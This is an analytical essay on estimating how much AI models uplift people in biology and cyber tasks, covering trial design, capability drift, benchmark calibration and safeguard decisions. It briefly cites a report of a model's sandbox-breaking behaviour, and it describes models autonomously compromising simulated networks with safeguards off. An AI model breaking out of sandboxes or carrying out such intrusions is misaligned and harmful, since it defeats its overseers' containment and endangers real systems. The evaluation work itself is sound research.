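An AI model can change while keeping the same name. In the spring of 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a company network. The earlier version finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Chance alone would give the newer version a lead at least that large about 18% of the time. But the newer version also finished a second simulation, which the earlier one had never finished, in 3 of 10 attempts.

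Developers also adjust safeguards after release. A stricter filter reduces the help ordinary users get from a model, and a newly discovered way around the filter increases it again. Meanwhile, users get better at writing prompts and spotting mistakes.

The control group's tools improve too. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. If everyone can download a model as good as the best ones from six months ago, the newest commercial model adds only six months of progress to what people can already do.

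A benchmark's bias can change even if its questions stay the same. If developers train each new model on material that resembles the test, scores rise faster than the ability the test is meant to measure. A rule that accurately converted scores into uplift for last year's models would then overstate uplift for this year's.

### What researchers report about their own trials

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 16 people who had run uplift trials or were running one. The interviews covered 16 studies, six of them in biology, with a median of 110 participants. The interviewees did not expect to publish three of the studies, so the interviews reveal problems that the public literature omits. They don't show how common each problem is, because the sample was small and included only one person from an AI company.

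One interviewee noticed that a public model had begun to refuse more requests, although its name had not changed, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If researchers running a three-month trial missed such an update, the interviewee said, they would be "comparing apples and oranges". According to Paskov and colleagues, the comparison with the control group can remain sound if everyone in the AI group gets the update at once, although the trial then measures the effect of a changing system. They say the comparison may fail if only some participants get the update.

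Interviewees also worried about control participants who secretly use AI. In a drug trial, people in the control group usually can't obtain the drug, but anyone can open a chatbot. If a fraction c of the control group gets the full benefit of AI, the measured uplift shrinks to (1 − c) times the true uplift. If c is 20%, a true uplift of 10 points would be measured as 8.

AI use by the control group was a minor problem in Active Site's laboratory trial, where four of the 76 control participants admitted to some. Even if all four had got the full benefit, a true uplift of 10 points would have appeared as about 9.5. In the computer trial by Scale AI and SecureBio, the researchers logged every request to the models they supplied, but *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that they could not rule out AI use elsewhere. The bias will probably grow as companies build AI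 into more everyday software.

Several interviewees said results go out of date. One expected the same participants to perform differently six months later, simply because they would be more used to the models. Another pointed out that a trial measures how well people use a model today, while a safety decision may depend on what they could do with it after several years of practice.

Comparisons with current tools can also hide a large cumulative change, which one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem. If five yearly trials each gave the control group the previous year's AI tools and found an uplift of 4 percentage points, no single result would look alarming, but the success rate would have risen by 20 points in total.

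The interviewees proposed several remedies. Developers could guarantee access to a fixed, clearly labelled version of a model for the length of a trial. Researchers could give the control group laptops that block AI sites, and offer an amnesty afterwards so that people can admit to breaking the rules. When a developer releases a product in stages for practical reasons, researchers could compare people who already have it with people who are still waiting. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends fixing the model version.

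Fixing the model version keeps the treatment constant during a trial, but a year-long trial then ends with a precise estimate of uplift for a model that is a year old.

### New models in the middle of a trial

Active Site began its trial on June 26, 2025, and let participants in the AI group use new models as they came out. Hong and colleagues report that the group got GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, so GPT-5 was available for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Opus 4.1 for the last five. Everyone in the group got access at the same time, so the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the result applies to a changing set of models.

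The available models also differed between tasks. RNA measurement opened at session 23, so participants had GPT-5 for 12 of the 17 sessions in which they could attempt it. Anyone who finished cell culture before August 7 did so without GPT-5. If AI seems to help more with one task than another, part of the difference may come from which models were available.

Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through data collection in the computer trial, and the researchers added it. Only 11% of participants used it, and they found no significant effect on the results, though with so few users they could have detected only a large one. The design gave some protection against the change. Participants doing the exam-style questions moved on to whichever test had the fewest completed answers, which spread the new model's influence over all the tests. They also alternated between working with and without AI, so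 both conditions covered roughly the same period.

No trial design can prevent AI models from changing after the trial ends. Active Site's trial finished on August 22, 2025. The paper is dated February 18, 2026, and cites Anthropic and OpenAI reports on models released that month.

### Adding drift to the error formula

Let v be a trial's variance and b its bias at the time of measurement. If the true uplift then rises by d points a month, the target after t months is dt points higher, and a trial result of that age has

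mean squared error = (b − dt)² + v

The basic formula still applies, but the bias changes as the result ages. In an invented example, the trial with 75 people per arm has a variance of about 33 squared points and no bias at first, and uplift rises by 1 point a month. After three months, drift adds 9 squared points to the mean squared error. After 5.8 months it adds 33, as much as the sampling error. With four times as many people, the variance falls to 8.3, and drift adds that much after 2.9 months.

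The result of a biased trial may become more accurate before it becomes less accurate. If a trial overstates uplift by 4 points and true uplift rises by 1 point a month, its average result will be exactly right after four months and 4 points too low after eight. Evaluators can't plan around this because they don't know the bias.

Evaluators can correct a trial result for drift they can predict. If they knew that uplift was rising by 1 point a month, they could add a point for each month since the trial. If they assumed 1 point and the true rate was 1.5, the remaining error would grow by half a point a month and would match the sampling error after 11.5 months.

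Changes in AI capabilities have been hard to predict. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded both trends. Task length would grow by a factor of 2.8 in a year at the first rate and 5.9 at the second, though this growth may not translate directly into uplift.

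Ageing also changes the choice between a trial and a benchmark, because evaluators can rerun the benchmark on each new model. The table assumes, as before, that a prediction based on the latest score has a standard error of 1 point. It gives the largest bias the prediction could have and still be more accurate than the old trial result.

| Age of trial result | Break-even bias, 75 people per arm | Break-even bias, 300 people per arm |
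|---|---|---|
| New | 5.7 points | 2.7 points |
| 3 months | 6.4 points | 4.0 points |
| 6 months | 8.3 points | 6.6 points |
| 12 months | 13.3 points | 12.3 points |

The larger trial is much more accurate than the smaller one when both are new, but after a year the extra 450 volunteers make little difference. The trials' loss of accuracy favours the benchmark only if the benchmark's own bias grows slowly. A benchmark prediction that starts 5 points too high and gets worse by half a point a month will be 11 points off after a year, which is still more accurate than either trial. If its bias grows by 1 point a month, it will be 17 points off and less accurate than both.

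### The best size for a trial that takes time

Recruiting more people takes longer, so a larger trial can end up less accurate. Imagine that researchers can recruit and test 25 people per arm each month. They fix the model at the start and apply the result to the model that is current when the trial ends. A trial with n people per arm then takes n/25 months. Its variance is 2,500/n, and with a drift of 1 point a month its mean squared error is

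2,500/n + (n/25)²

The first term falls as the trial grows and the second rises.

| People per arm | Months | Sampling variance | Squared drift | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 50 | 2 | 50 | 4 | 54 |
| 92 | 3.7 | 27 | 14 | 41 |
| 150 | 6 | 17 | 36 | 53 |
| 300 | 12 | 8 | 144 | 152 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives n³ = 2,500 × 25² ÷ 2 = 781,250, so the best size is about 92 people per arm. A year-long trial with 300 people per arm would be less accurate than a one-month trial with 25. Researchers don't need to hit the best size exactly, since anything from 75 to 115 people per arm gives an error of about 43 or less.

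In general, the best size is the cube root of Vr²/(2d²), where V is the sampling variance with one person per arm (2,500 here), r is the number of people per arm that researchers can test each month, and d is the monthly drift. Testing people twice as fast raises the best size to 146 per arm and lowers the error from 41 to 26. Doubling the drift instead reduces the best size to 58 per arm.

A delay in publishing the result also increases the error. If analysis and review take six months after the last volunteer finishes, about as long as Active Site's paper took, the best size falls to 61 volunteers per arm and the lowest possible error rises to 112. Faster reporting would then improve accuracy more than extra volunteers could.

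The calculation also shows how much error comes from freezing the model. If researchers instead gave each new volunteer the latest model, the average volunteer would test a model from halfway through the trial. The result would be only half as old when the trial ended, and the lowest possible error would again be 26, with 146 people per arm. But the researchers could no longer say which model the result described, which matters if a developer has to decide about one particular release.

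Active Site randomised all 153 people at once rather than recruiting month by month, so with more laboratory space it could have tested more people in the same eight weeks. Quadrupling its laboratory places would have given it the 315 or so people per group that it needed for adequate statistical power. Running about four rounds in the same laboratory would also have reached that number, but it would have taken about eight months and so made the result older.

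Real drift is also less steady than 1 point a month, because much of the change comes when developers release new models. Suppose a new release raises uplift by 6 points every six months, with no change in between. A trial that ends just before a release has no drift error, while one that ends just after it has a squared drift of 36, which is more than the sampling variance with 75 people per arm. Starting soon after a release can therefore matter more than the number of volunteers.

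### When people refuse to work without AI

Change can also make a trial harder to run, as METR found when it measured how much AI speeds up software development. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes METR's first trial, which used AI tools available from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

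Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Becker and colleagues warned that better models might speed up the same kind of work.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

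If we treat the two estimates as independent, the change from 19% longer to 18% shorter is about 2.4 times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the second estimate covers only the developers who came back, and they worked on different tasks.

METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those METR surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Others submitted such tasks but were less likely to finish them if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

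If developers keep the tasks on which AI helps most out of a trial, the measured benefit can fall while the real one grows. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on three-fifths of a developer's tasks and 60% on the rest, and all the tasks would take equally long without AI. The average saving is 30%, but if the developer keeps half of the tasks with the larger saving out of the trial, it will measure 22.5%. A year later, better AI saves 80% on the tasks where it used to save 60%, which raises the true average to 38%. If the developer now keeps all of those tasks out, the trial will measure only 10%.

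METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. It is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole trial. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would have less power to detect an effect. METR also plans to use questionnaires, although the developers in its first trial misjudged even the direction of the effect.

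Biology trials usually assign fixed tasks, so participants can't withhold any. They can still refuse to join, or leave when they learn that they won't get AI. There is no sign that people left Active Site's trial for this reason, as 13 people in the AI group and 12 in the control group dropped out or missed too many sessions. However, the trial excluded anyone who would not accept random assignment, and more students may refuse it as they get used to working with AI.

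### From assisted to autonomous action

In cybersecurity, evaluators increasingly want to know what a system can do by itself, as well as what people can do with it. If a system can carry out a whole attack after one instruction, the skill of the person instructing it matters much less.

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. On average, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The range had no active defenders and did not penalise actions that would set off alarms. AISI warned that environments without defences would soon be so easy that they could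 not distinguish between the strongest models.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, which it expected to withstand every model released in 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range has stronger security and no planted route in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI said the models compromised the network "without human help", in a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

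A trial with novices would add little to this result. If a system succeeds by itself 90% of the time and unaided novices never succeed, the uplift for novices who leave it to work is 90 percentage points, and testing the system alone is enough to show this. The benchmark is less biased here because uplift no longer depends much on the user. Novices might lower the success rate by interfering, as participants in the computer trial did when they overruled correct answers, but an attacker doesn't need to.

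The cost of a successful run may also matter more than the success rate. The median successful run on Zero Energy cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Once a system needs no skilled operator, the number of attacks depends partly on how many runs an attacker can afford, which an uplift trial doesn't measure.

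Zero Energy is still a proxy for a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models unintended access to internal systems. The simulated network was small, lacked the cloud services that most organisations use, and had automated protection but no security staff to respond. These conditions made the task easier than a real attack. But AISI expects that larger budgets, better tools or a human guiding the model could improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so an uplift trial could still test whether people can get around the safeguards or steer a model past an obstacle.

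In biology, an AI system could take over the planning, but someone still has to handle the samples. In Active Site's cloning task, 41% of the people with a workable plan carried it out. If AI gave everyone such a plan and manual skill stayed the same, success would rise from 16% to at most about 41%. Only a laboratory trial could show how many people would still fail at the practical work.

### Whether a positive finding stays relevant

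If capabilities only grow, evidence that a model is dangerous should stay relevant after that model is obsolete. For example, if last year's model raised novices' success by 10 points, this year's should raise it by at least as much. The argument is strongest when the baseline is fixed, as in OpenAI's biology threshold, which compares a model with the tools available in 2021. By this reasoning, a developer that has already strengthened its safeguards has little need to repeat the trial for every new model.

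A reassuring result doesn't last in the same way. Suppose a trial with 300 people per arm estimates an uplift of 2 points, with a standard error of 2.9, and the threshold is 8. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval is about 6.8 points, which is good evidence that the model is below the threshold. If uplift rises by 1 point a month, that limit will reach 8 in just over five weeks. Active Site's finding of no significant uplift with mid-2025 models is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

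There is less reason to rely on old positive findings when the baseline changes. Suppose a commercial model raises people's success rate from 10% to 20%, and six months later an equally capable open-weight model appears. People with AI still succeed 20% of the time, so the danger has not fallen. But the commercial model no longer adds anything to what is freely available, so restricting it would achieve less.

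Safeguards and defences can also reduce what an attacker achieves, even as models improve. A finding from a model without safeguards may not apply to the public version. In cybersecurity, organisations can fix the weaknesses a model exploits. After the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and advised them to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. If organisations follow that advice, attacks could succeed less often than they did in tests on unpatched systems.

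A newer model is not necessarily more capable at every task. Anthropic ranked Claude Opus 5 below the earlier Mythos 5 for chemical and biological risk. A developer that assumed capabilities grow steadily would have overestimated Opus 5 in this area.

The original finding may also have been wrong. If a model's true uplift is 2 points and a trial has a standard error of 5.8 points, the result will exceed a threshold of 8 about 15% of the time. If uplift rose by 1 point a month, later models would reach the threshold after six months, and the finding would be correct for them. If uplift stopped rising before then, a developer that never repeated the trial would keep its extra safeguards because of a chance result.

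## Using trials to calibrate benchmarks

Evaluators can use benchmarks and trials together. They could run a few trials, compare the results with the benchmark scores of the models that participants used, and work out how much uplift goes with a given score. They could then predict a new model's uplift from its score. Old trials would keep some of their value because evaluators would use them to interpret new scores.

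### Two proposals

SecureBio uses the term "correlates of uplift" for benchmark results that track how much a model helps people in practice. The name comes from vaccine research, where a correlate of protection is an easily measured immune response, such as an antibody level, that predicts whether a vaccine will prevent disease. SecureBio would start from the details of a trial. If one model helped participants avoid a common laboratory mistake and another didn't, evaluators would check whether the two models also differ on benchmark questions about the laboratory method involved. If no benchmark covers the mistake, they could write one. Developers could then use these benchmarks before release, at a fraction of a trial's cost.

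In a post for METR, Luca Righetti proposes that researchers run in-depth trials about every six months and use the results to check the benchmarks that developers run on each model in between. SecureBio thinks researchers might manage one trial a year. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four leading models came out while Active Site was running its trial. Righetti suggests that if decision-makers ever needed constant evidence, a "continuous" trial could keep recruiting people and testing new models as they appear.

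Righetti limits his proposal to releases that developers can at least partly reverse. If a trial shows that a hosted model is more dangerous than its scores suggested, the developer can tighten the safeguards, which isn't possible once people have downloaded a model's weights.

He thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between his estimates for two benchmarks, about $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. But the trial also occupied a team of four for more than a year.

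### The Prentice condition

Medical researchers face a similar problem. Learning whether a treatment extends life can take decades, so they often measure something sooner, such as tumour size. In 1989, Ross Prentice stated a condition under which an early measurement can replace the final outcome.

Suppose researchers give some volunteers access to AI (W), grade each volunteer's written plan (S), and want to know who would complete the laboratory task (Y). X stands for what they knew about each volunteer beforehand, such as previous training. The plan satisfies the Prentice condition if

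Y ⊥ W | S, X

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "given". The condition is that AI can affect success only by changing the plan, so among people with equally good plans and the same background, those who had AI must be exactly as likely to succeed as those who didn't. The condition fails if the model also helps people rescue an experiment that is going wrong.

### The surrogate index

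Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, extend this idea to several early measurements at once. They combine the measurements into a single prediction of the final outcome:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The surrogate index is the average final outcome among people with early measurements s and background x. Researchers estimate it from a dataset that contains both early and final outcomes, then apply it to an experiment that has only the early ones. The difference in the average index between the experiment's two groups is the estimated effect. The method requires a fair comparison between the groups, which randomisation provides, and the Prentice condition. It also requires comparability, meaning that the early measurements predict the final outcome in the same way in both datasets.

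Suppose AI raises the share of volunteers with a workable plan from 20% to 50%. Suppose also that, in earlier records, 40% of people with a workable plan completed the task, as did 5% of people without one. The predicted success rate is then 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 5 = 12% without AI and 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 5 = 22.5% with it, an uplift of 10.5 percentage points.

If the model also helps at the laboratory bench, so that 50% of AI users with a workable plan succeed, the true uplift is 15.5 points and the prediction is 5 points too low. Comparability would fail if the earlier records came from professional biologists, 80% of whom succeed with a workable plan and 10% without one. The predicted uplift would then be 21 points, twice the true 10.5. More volunteers would not correct either error. Athey and colleagues derive general formulas for both biases. The bias from poor comparability tends to be small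 when the treatment barely changes the surrogate, so it matters most for models that greatly improve people's plans.

A surrogate can also improve while the real outcome stays the same. Athey and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that learns that clicks on its informative advertisements are often followed by purchases. When it tests a clickbait advertisement, clicks rise and the company predicts more sales, but nobody has become more interested in the product. Adding a second surrogate, such as time spent on the website, would reduce the error. Training a model on benchmark-like questions can mislead evaluators in the same way.

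The outcome can even get worse. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) describes the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment is associated with a higher surrogate, and a higher surrogate with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. A model might have this effect if it made plans more detailed but added errors that novices couldn't spot.

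### How surrogate predictions have fared

Athey and colleagues tested their method on nine years of follow-up data from participants in a Californian job-training programme. In Riverside, the programme raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. An index built with data from three other places predicted 6.1 points from the first 18 months of Riverside data. Assuming that the average effect over those 18 months would last gave an estimate of 11.7 points.

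The prediction was close even though a statistical test rejected comparability between Riverside and the other places. But without assuming comparability, the same data would be consistent with anything from −7.6 to +19.4 points, so most of the method's precision depends on an assumption that was not quite true.

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, repeated this kind of check on nine long-running randomised trials in development economics. The surrogate predictions underestimated positive long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, and every prediction method they tried had a negative bias. They suspect the early data missed some of the ways the programmes worked. The predictions were also less noisy, with standard errors averaging 52% of those from the long-term results.

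Suppose σ is the standard error of the long-term result. A prediction with the average bias and precision has the lower mean squared error when

0.05² + (0.52σ)² < σ²

or when σ is above about 0.06 standard deviations. In a simple trial with two equal groups, that means fewer than about 580 people per group. Most uplift trials are far smaller, so a surrogate this good would be worth having.

Evaluators couldn't count on getting one, though. Bernard and colleagues found no evidence that the bias was smaller when the index fitted its original data better. The bias can also have the opposite sign. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes how this happens when people receive further help after the early measurement. The index attributes the benefit of that later help to the early results, so it predicts too large an effect for a new treatment.

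### From volunteers to models

A benchmark score doesn't fit Prentice's condition as well as a volunteer's plan does, because a model's score is the same no matter who uses the model. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, examines this difficulty for companies that test changes to AI products. He argues that they need "trial-level surrogacy", which means that across many past changes, the effect on the test score has to predict the effect on users. For dangerous capabilities, the equivalent requirement is that models with higher scores give people more uplift.

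He proves that trial-level surrogacy and the Prentice condition can each hold without the other. For instance, AI might help only by improving plans in every trial, but planning might determine success at one laboratory task and hardly matter at another. Equal improvements in planning would then produce very different uplifts.

Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 headline experiments from the news site Upworthy. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the experiments measured how often real readers clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, but clearer headlines did not reliably attract more clicks. After he corrected for noise, the ratings explained only 2.3% of the variation in the headlines' effects on clicks. His decision rule would have sent every headline to a test with real readers if the risk of adopting a worse headline were capped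 at 10%.

A strong correlation can also be misleading. Schultzberg constructs two groups of product changes. Scores and outcomes are unrelated within each group, but when he pools the groups, the squared correlation is 0.81. Similarly, if researchers tested weak models on hard tasks and strong models on easier ones, uplift might rise with the benchmark score only because the tasks differed.

### When AI predictions replace human participants

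Spotify researchers Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) also studied whether companies can replace the people in their experiments with AI predictions of what people would do, in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*. They used 417 Upworthy experiments that compared a headline phrased as a question with one that wasn't. They asked GPT-4o mini to predict each headline's click rate ten times and averaged the answers.

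| Source of estimate | Effect of a question headline on click rate | Share of human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real readers | −0.116 points | 100% |
| Raw AI predictions | −0.045 points | 39% |
| Calibrated with a straight line | −0.056 points | 48% |
| Calibrated with a random forest | −0.079 points | 68% |
| Calibrated with boosted trees | −0.072 points | 62% |

The last two methods can fit curved relationships, and Persson and colleagues conclude that these methods close the gap. The remaining differences are small enough to be due to chance, but both estimates are still about a third below the human effect, so the experiment doesn't show whether calibration removed all the bias.

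With random assignment and enough data, researchers can recover a treatment's effect on people. Replacing the people with LLM predictions makes the result valid "only by assumption, not by design", according to Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*. Researchers can check the assumptions against old experiments, but a calibration rule that passes may still fail on a new kind of treatment. The rule also requires the human data that the company had hoped to avoid collecting, and it may stop working within months if the AI model changes.

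Conditions for calibration were unusually good in this case because there were thousands of similar past experiments and the treatments were a few words of text. Uplift evaluators have no such archive. For them, a new kind of treatment would be a model that helps people in a way earlier models couldn't, such as by watching their laboratory work through a camera. A rule based on written questions could miss that benefit completely.

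### Combining a trial with a calibrated prediction

When evaluators have both a trial result and a calibrated prediction for the same model, they can average the two. Persson and colleagues suggest weighting each estimate by its precision, which is one divided by its variance.

The invented trial with 75 people per arm has a variance of about 33 squared points. Suppose that, across many earlier models, the prediction's error averaged zero and had a standard deviation of 5 points, or a variance of 25. The prediction for any one model still has a fixed bias, but evaluators now know how large such biases tend to be, so they can treat the bias as one more source of variance. The weights are

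trial: (1/33) ÷ (1/33 + 1/25) ≈ 0.43

prediction: (1/25) ÷ (1/33 + 1/25) ≈ 0.57

and the variance of the combined estimate is

1 ÷ (1/33 + 1/25) ≈ 14.2

The combined estimate has a standard deviation of about 3.8 points, compared with 5.8 for the trial and 5 for the prediction. A trial alone would need about 175 people per arm to be this precise. If the trial gave an uplift of 16 points and the prediction was 8, the combined estimate would be about 11.4.

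The calculation assumes that the two errors are independent. They won't be if evaluators used the same trial to fit the calibration rule. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation would be 4.6 points instead of 3.8. Averaging also can't remove a bias that both estimates share, and any bias in the trials used for calibration carries over to the prediction.

The combined estimate can still be more accurate than the trial alone if the calibration is somewhat off. If the prediction were 5 points too high on average, the combined estimate would be 2.8 points too high on average, but its mean squared error would be about 22, compared with 33 for the trial. The trial alone would be more accurate only if the prediction's average error exceeded about 7.6 points.

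### Whether there are enough trials

Evaluators have to get the figure of 5 points by comparing past predictions with past trial results. The gap between the two has a variance of 58, of which 25 comes from error in the prediction and 33 from chance in the trials, so evaluators would subtract the 33. With only four trials, if the gaps follow a bell curve, the estimate of the remaining 25 would have a standard error of about 47, and evaluators could hardly tell whether the prediction was excellent or useless. To bring that standard error down to 5, they would need about 270 trials, which would take 135 years at two a year. With 300 people per arm, they would still need about 90 trials.

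Schultzberg's simulations gave similar results. He set his rule so that fewer than 5% of the changes a company launched without a live test would be harmful. When he estimated the rule from 100 past changes, it missed that target in 20% of simulated datasets. With 400 past changes, it missed in 6%.

SecureBio considers Active Site's trial the only uplift study so far that is large enough. The smaller studies can't simply be pooled with it because they tested different tasks and people, such as biologists writing protocols or novices answering exam questions. Even Active Site's trial provides only one data point for calibration, since participants could switch between models from three companies.

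Newer models also tend to score higher than any model in the calibration data. Suppose researchers run four trials with 75 people per arm, on models that scored 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% on a benchmark, and fit a straight line to the results. The standard error of the predicted uplift is about 2.9 points for a model that scores 45%, but more than 9 points for one that scores 80%, so a single new trial of the second model would be more precise. These errors are a best case, because they assume that every model's true uplift lies exactly on the line. SecureBio warns that usefulness can jump once models pass a certain level of ability, as happened with coding agents, even while benchmark scores rise smoothly.

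Testing several models in one trial would help calibrate benchmarks. Righetti points out that most of a trial's costs are fixed and adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited participants. Four separate trials of this size would need 600 people, but a single trial with four AI groups and a shared control group would need 375. Researchers would test all the models on the same task with similar volunteers, and including an older, weaker model would widen the range of scores. They would still have to extrapolate beyond that range for next year's models.

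If evaluators run trials only on models with high benchmark scores, they won't notice when a low score stops meaning low uplift. Schultzberg recommends randomly selecting some of the changes that the rule would have approved and testing them with people anyway. For uplift, that would mean running trials on some models that had been cleared based on their benchmark scores.

### Records that link failures to benchmark questions

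Calibrating benchmarks from success rates alone requires far more trials than anyone is likely to run, but researchers can also examine the hundreds of failed attempts in a single trial. To do so, they need complete chat transcripts (including images, dates and model versions), laboratory notebooks, requests for materials, and the result of each attempt at each step.

With those records, reviewers could sort failures by cause. If the model gave wrong advice, they could turn it into benchmark questions to see when later models stop making the same mistakes. If a participant rejected good advice or never asked for help, evaluators would need a test that includes users. If a participant handled the samples badly, evaluators would need laboratory work.

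A reader of SecureBio's post suggested using Active Site's transcripts to check whether newer models would have given better answers, and then whether those answers would have changed the outcome. Suppose researchers estimate from a newer model's answers that 60% of the AI group would have a workable plan for the cloning task, instead of 38%. If 41% of the people with a workable plan still succeeded, the group's success rate would be 0.60 × 41% ≈ 25%, up from 16%. Researchers could publish that prediction before the next trial and then compare it with the result.

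The prediction could easily be too high. If researchers give the new model only the questions the old one failed, it will seem to have improved even if it hasn't. A model that answers correctly half the time at random would correct half of its own mistakes on a second try, so researchers should rerun the old model too. The extra people with workable plans might also be less skilled than those who managed to plan with the old model. Margueritte and colleagues warn that a common cause, such as general ability, can make a surrogate look more influential than it is in this way. A better answer early on would also have changed the rest of the conversation, and a transcript can't show how.

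Researchers need equally detailed records from the control group to tell whether an improvement is uplift. They also have to arrange access to the transcripts before the trial begins, or they may lose evidence, as Active Site did with the Claude conversations it couldn't export.

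## Deciding with limited time and unequal costs of error

Mean squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, but they have different consequences for a developer deciding on safeguards. An underestimate may lead the developer to release a dangerous model without enough protection (a miss), and an overestimate may lead it to add unnecessary safeguards (a false alarm).

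Many false alarms block people with harmless questions. Anthropic offers its strongest model in two versions. Fable is open to everyone, while Mythos has fewer restrictions and goes only to organisations Anthropic has vetted. Fable's filters block most biology research tasks and pass them to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut these blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. If Anthropic was right to remove those blocks, most of the tasks the original filter stopped were harmless.

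Failing to detect a dangerous capability could lead to deaths. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Blocking a suspicious user doesn't show how much the model would have helped them, so cases like this can't replace an estimate of uplift.

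### When safeguards are worth their cost

Suppose a trial and a calibrated benchmark together give an estimated uplift of 5 points, with a standard deviation of 3.8, and the developer wants stronger safeguards if the true uplift exceeds 10. With no other information, evaluators can model the true uplift as a bell curve centred on 5. The threshold is 5 ÷ 3.8 = 1.32 standard deviations above the centre, so the chance that the true uplift exceeds 10 is about 9.4%.

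Call this probability p, the cost of a miss M and the cost of a false alarm F. Leaving the safeguards off has an expected cost of pM, and adding them has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Adding them is cheaper on average if

M/F > (1 − p)/p = 0.906 ÷ 0.094 ≈ 9.6

Safeguards are justified if a miss would be more than roughly ten times as harmful as a false alarm, even though the model is probably below the threshold. If the safeguards would prevent only half the harm from a miss, a miss would have to be about 19 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify them.

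The table gives the lowest estimated uplift at which safeguards are worth adopting. The standard deviations are for a trial with 300 people per arm (2.9), the combined estimate (3.8) and a trial with 75 people per arm (5.8).

| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Break-even probability | SD of 2.9 | SD of 3.8 | SD of 5.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
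| 10 | 9.1% | 6.1 points | 4.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.2 points | 1.1 points | −3.5 points |

Noisier evidence lowers the cut-off if a miss is more harmful than the opposite error, but precision has no effect on it if the two are equally harmful. In the bottom right cell, the developer should add safeguards even if people in the trial did slightly worse with AI, because a trial this small can't rule out a large uplift.

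That last result should make readers suspicious, and it depends on treating every possible uplift as equally plausible before the trial. If evaluators had instead expected an uplift of about 2 points, with a standard deviation of 4, based on earlier models, then weighting that expectation and the trial result by their precision would give an estimate of 3.6 points with a standard deviation of 2.8. The chance of exceeding 10 would fall to about 1%, and a miss would have to be about 100 times as bad as a false alarm to justify safeguards. Two people who agree about the trial and about how bad each error would be can still disagree about safeguards because they started with different expectations.

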